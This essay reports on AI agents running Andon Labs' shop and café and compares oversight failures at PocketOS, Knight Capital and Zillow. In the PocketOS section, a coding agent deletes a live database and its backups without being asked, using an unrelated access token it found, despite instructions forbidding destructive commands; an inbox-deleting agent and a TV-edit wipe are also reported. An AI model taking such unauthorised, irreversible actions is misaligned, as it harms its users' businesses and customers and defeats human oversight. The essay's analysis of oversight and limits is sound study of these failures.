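1. Luna wrote an employee handbook before the worker started. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder.
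2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of these cases. It gave warnings and extra training for months but did nothing that affected the worker's contract.
3. The worker broke other instructions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes a trip to buy snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop unattended.
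4. Staff at Andon Labs intervened. They told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
5. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

If the first four late arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, the handbook would have allowed dismissal after the fourth. The worker was late 13 more times after that. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports Andon Labs' view that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. The agent therefore failed by doing too little for months, which a supervisor who watches only for harsh decisions would miss.

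The staff steered Luna toward recommending dismissal by the way they phrased their question, though they did not tell it to dismiss anyone. Barmann thought that the people behind the project had led Luna to its decision. Luna had just read a rule about lateness when it had to say whether someone late for 17 of 23 shifts was a good fit, which left it few plausible answers. Nobody knows what it would have recommended if the staff had asked only how the shop was doing, or had asked it to find out why the worker was late. The final human review was also less independent than it looks, because the reviewers worked for the company that had asked for the recommendation.

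The reminder did not fix Luna's memory problem. The handbook was already in Luna's stored notes, so the reminder added nothing new and only brought the rule to Luna's attention for one decision. In tests by Vahdat and Vaezipoor, agents followed stored corrections far more often when the software showed each rule at the step where it applied. Andon Labs could do this by having ordinary software count late arrivals and show Luna the attendance policy at the third one. The reports of the dismissal mention no such change. The Next Web notes that every important decision by Luna so far had followed a prompt from a person.

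Luna then made another mistake. It had just dismissed an unreliable worker, but it quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment and was possibly underqualified.

Reports disagree about which model made these decisions. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. A firm therefore can't tell from this case whether a newer model would remember its own handbook.

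### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). An agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, set the menu prices, applied for permits, chose suppliers and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack.

Reports from the café's first weeks seem to conflict. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, from 15 May, reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days, or about $290 a day. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), also from May, says the café was struggling to make a profit. It had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

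Both accounts can be right, because one is about sales and the other is about what remained after expenses. Early sales also included some unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both, they made up almost a third of it. The café still had to make those 300 coffees, for which it received about $3.17 each. However, some of the spending may have been on one-time opening costs, since Mona's first list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit. The May figures don't show whether the café could cover its costs.

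The baristas were the first to notice many of Mona's mistakes. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes went bad, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

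The shelf was a record of the café's experience for staff and customers, but Mona could not learn from it. The useful lesson from the eggs was to check each ingredient against a list of the kitchen's equipment before ordering. Unlike a note about eggs, that check would also prevent an order for frozen pizzas. The published anecdotes describe staff correcting individual purchases but no such rule.

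Mona's treatment of its staff followed a similar pattern. A barista told the news agency AFP that the pay was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay. According to Fortune, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But the café needs a leave calendar that the shift-planning software must follow, so that employees don't have to repeat holiday requests, much as Claudius needed a stock list that showed what it had paid.

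The EU's oversight duties for AI used in hiring do not apply yet, so Mona's staff rely for protection on ordinary employment law and on Andon Labs' willingness to step in.

### What a shop without a comparison can show

One shop is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Luna went months without applying its own attendance policy, and any firm that plans to let an agent manage staff should test whether the agent applies its own policies. A single shop can also show who noticed a problem and what they did next, which usage records often lack.

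Stories about agents' mistakes are poor evidence of how often agents make them, because people remember the strange orders and forget the ordinary ones. Luna, for example, once ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. A single shop's losses also don't show that an agent manages worse than a person would, since many new shops and cafés run by people lose money in their first months too.

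Sales figures are also unreliable because many customers came to the place because an AI ran it, and others came to trick it. *On Running a Real Business*, a page in Luna's voice, says that novelty brings people in only once. Profit was not the staff's main concern either. The store lead told Axios, "We're not pushing sales," and said they were watching what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

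Andon Labs benefits from attention whether its agents succeed or fail. It earns money by testing AI models, and in September it began offering Pion, the agent software behind its businesses, to other firms through a waiting list. A story about exploding eggs is good publicity, so there is less reason to trust the company's account of its own failures than that of a firm that would want to hide them. Barmann called Andon Market a stunt, though one that might foreshadow what happens in ordinary businesses.

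Andon Labs' Y Combinator profile calls the safety provided by human oversight "a mirage". The company's own shops are poor evidence for that view, because people kept Claudius from paying suppliers without approval, stopped the onion contract and made Luna look up its attendance policy. These interventions do not prove that human oversight is reliable, because nobody counted the mistakes people missed.

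Project Vend could have provided stronger evidence with little extra effort. Anthropic had four machines in three cities, and could have required the price check at two machines for a month and then at the other two, without changing the models or tools. Each machine would have needed its own agent and notes so that lessons from one didn't reach the others. Four machines are too few for a precise estimate, but this comparison would have separated the effect of the price check from that of a newer model. If many firms adopt Pion, Andon Labs could run the same comparison across them. It would also help to record each intervention and check a month later whether the agent still behaves differently, which would have revealed Claudius's return to discount codes.

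## Failures of oversight in automated operations

The mistakes in Andon Labs' shops were mostly small, and staff usually had time to deal with them. Automated systems at the software company PocketOS, the trading firm Knight Capital and the property company Zillow did far more damage before anyone stopped them. PocketOS was using an AI agent. Knight Capital and Zillow used older kinds of software, but court and regulatory documents describe in detail who could have intervened and when.

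### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
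2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses.
4. It sent Railway one command. Nine seconds later, the live data was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

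The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had any record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken these rules by assuming the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its decision. But the instructions did not stop the command, and Crane concluded that the systems that carry out commands have to enforce such rules themselves.

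An approval gate can fail in the same way if it exists only as an instruction. In *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), the accountancy body ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting on an email inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. Yue stopped it by switching off the computer. ICAEW says that Crane was also monitoring the agent, but a single command had already done the damage.

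**Access.** The token had full power over PocketOS's Railway account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment. He admits that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Apart from a login system for outside apps, none of the options he lists limits a token to one kind of action, so a narrower token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete its data.

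Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately, without asking for confirmation. A confirmation prompt might not have helped, since the agent could have answered it. Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message. Even then, a tired person might approve the request by reflex, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with a dangerous command.

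**Recoverability.** Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But for more than 30 hours it could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and the rental companies went a weekend without their records. A firm should test how long recovery takes before relying on it.

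A week later, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions through the software interface now also wait 48 hours. Railway delays the deletion of backups too, and says it will make the choice of token clearer. An agent can still give the command, but a person has two days to reverse it. That would have been enough time for Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes. The delay would not save records that nobody opens for months, such as the ice cream retailer's sales from last summer. In the post, Crane demands changes from PocketOS's suppliers but announces no new controls at PocketOS.

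### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital's failure is unusually well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's routing software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the software's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

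On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending new orders after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

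| When | Chance to intervene | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Check the installation | No procedure required a second technician to look |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | 97 automatic emails mentioned a Power Peg error | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| After trading opened | Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account | The monitoring screen had no alarms, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
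| During the trading | Engineers tried to repair the running system | They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too |

Knight's engineers removed a recent change, which is often a sensible way to fix software, but this made the problem worse because they did not yet know the cause. They could have disconnected the system first and looked for the cause afterwards, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

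The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. A person would have needed longer than that just to look up the limit, which was not on the screen.

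Knight had also learned too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised Knight for guarding only against a repeat of the same error.

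Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, applied limits to orders and responded to incidents.

### Zillow: prices that analysts could not change

Zillow, which runs property websites, began buying houses for cash in 2018 to renovate and resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, and the programme lost about $304 million, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. The cause of the losses is still in dispute.

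Investors say Zillow misled them about how it set prices. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) draws on press reports and accounts from anonymous former employees. A court has yet to test these claims, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

According to the complaint, Zillow fell behind its buying target and its rival Opendoor in early 2021. Managers responded with "Project Ketchup", and Zillow's software began adding up to 7% to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had set. One former analyst could change other figures in the pricing spreadsheet but not this kind of addition. In one case, it raised an $800,000 valuation by $75,000. By September, 90% of offers included additions. When analysts complained, the machine-learning team told them that the system was working correctly.

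Zillow aimed for a profit of no more than 2% on resale, so paying an extra 7% could easily turn a profit into a loss. For example, if an analyst valued a house at $400,000 and Zillow could resell it for $408,000, the extra 7% would raise the purchase price to $428,000, and Zillow would lose $20,000 before other costs.

Several explanations compete:

- Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed house prices that were far less predictable than expected, according to Zillow Group (2021).
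- Fortune (2022) reports that the algorithm struggled in an overheated market and that, in analysts' view, the company believed its inflated numbers.
- The investors blame managers for raising the algorithm's prices to buy more houses.
- Zillow also had a renovation backlog. The complaint says it had cut contractors' pay until many refused its work. An unsold house cost about $225 a day to hold, so the 6,648 houses that Zillow added to its stock in the third quarter would have cost about $1.5 million a day.

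These explanations can all be partly true. The complaint itself says that Zillow had been offering too little in early 2021, so some increase was reasonable. It is unclear who had taken the analysts' power to set prices. One former employee said that Zillow put the additions on top of the algorithm's prices without changing the algorithm, which suggests that managers had taken over. But the analyst who could not change the additions thought they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast for the next two or three months, which would mean that another prediction had replaced the analysts' judgment.

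The same analyst reviewed houses that had failed to sell and always concluded that they would have sold at the original valuation. These reviews are limited evidence because they left out houses that had sold, and because Zillow judged the analyst partly on the accuracy of those valuations.

Zillow was also slow to learn whether its prices were right. It raised its offers after strong profits on houses it had bought earlier, and by the time it could see how the houses bought at the higher prices sold, it had bought thousands more. Zillow paused new contracts in October, but the complaint says it still bought 8,594 houses in the fourth quarter because it had already agreed to buy them. It left the business instead of changing how it priced houses. It could have tried the higher offers in a few cities and waited for resales before extending them.

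### Speed, reversibility and the possible loss

| Case | How long the damage took | Could the firm undo it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Yes, but only after a weekend of disruption | Manual work and lost service, with the data apparently restored |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Only by trading out of its positions at market prices | More than $460 million |
| Zillow | Several months | Only by reselling the houses | About $304 million in one quarter, with more expected |

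Human monitoring failed for a different reason in each case. Crane had no time to react. Knight's staff saw the problem but could not diagnose it in time, and a faster alarm might have helped them. Zillow's analysts had months and, by their own account, understood the problem, but they did not have the authority they needed to change the price.

Knight and PocketOS could both have lost more than they did. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, and its losses would have grown if prices had moved further against it. PocketOS could have permanently lost three months of records if Railway had not kept backups elsewhere. Another agent reportedly wiped a television show's finished season and months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

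Cases like these can't show how often oversight fails, because incident reports leave out the errors that people caught. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) appears in a public database of AI incidents because the deletion harmed the company and its customers. If Crane had been asked to approve the deletion and had refused, there would probably be no entry. An approval gate that stopped 99 out of 100 dangerous commands would produce one public failure and 99 unreported successes. Early entries can also overstate the harm. This one records significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

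### Limits that work without a watcher

Suppose a software fault makes the retailer's purchasing agent send the same order for 200 cases of ice cream every second. Each order costs €4,000 and looks normal, so checks on individual orders don't stop them. If a planner notices after ten minutes, the agent will already have ordered €2.4 million of ice cream. A daily spending limit of €50,000 would stop the agent after 12 orders, even if nobody was watching or knew what had gone wrong.

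Access limits work the same way. An agent without permission to delete the sales database can't delete it, however it interprets its task. But these limits work only if the permissions are set correctly. ICAEW cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro disrupted one of the company's cloud tools for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person. If that is right, Amazon could have prevented the disruption by checking those permissions before the agent started work.

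Limits also block useful actions. Suppose the €50,000 limit delays useful orders on ten hot days a year, and each delay costs the retailer €2,000 in profit, or €20,000 a year in total. A limit that prevents a €300,000 loss then pays for itself only if such a loss would otherwise happen more than once every 15 years. The retailer could reduce the lost profit by having a planner on call to raise the limit. For Knight, a false alarm would have been more serious, because the firm handled about a tenth of US share trading.

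Narrow access also has drawbacks. An agent that can't change live systems can't repair one overnight, and staff have to grant new permissions whenever its work changes. Abdelwahab points out that many ordinary scripts rely on Railway to carry out commands without asking, so requiring a person to confirm every deletion would interrupt them. Railway's 48-hour delay lets those scripts keep running. But the retailer can't delay an order that has to ship the same day, so it needs a spending limit for such orders instead.

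A limit does little to restrain people who can change it. Zillow's managers wanted to buy more houses, so they would probably have raised any purchase limit they controlled. A limit on losses would have been more useful, provided that only someone outside the home-buying business could raise it.
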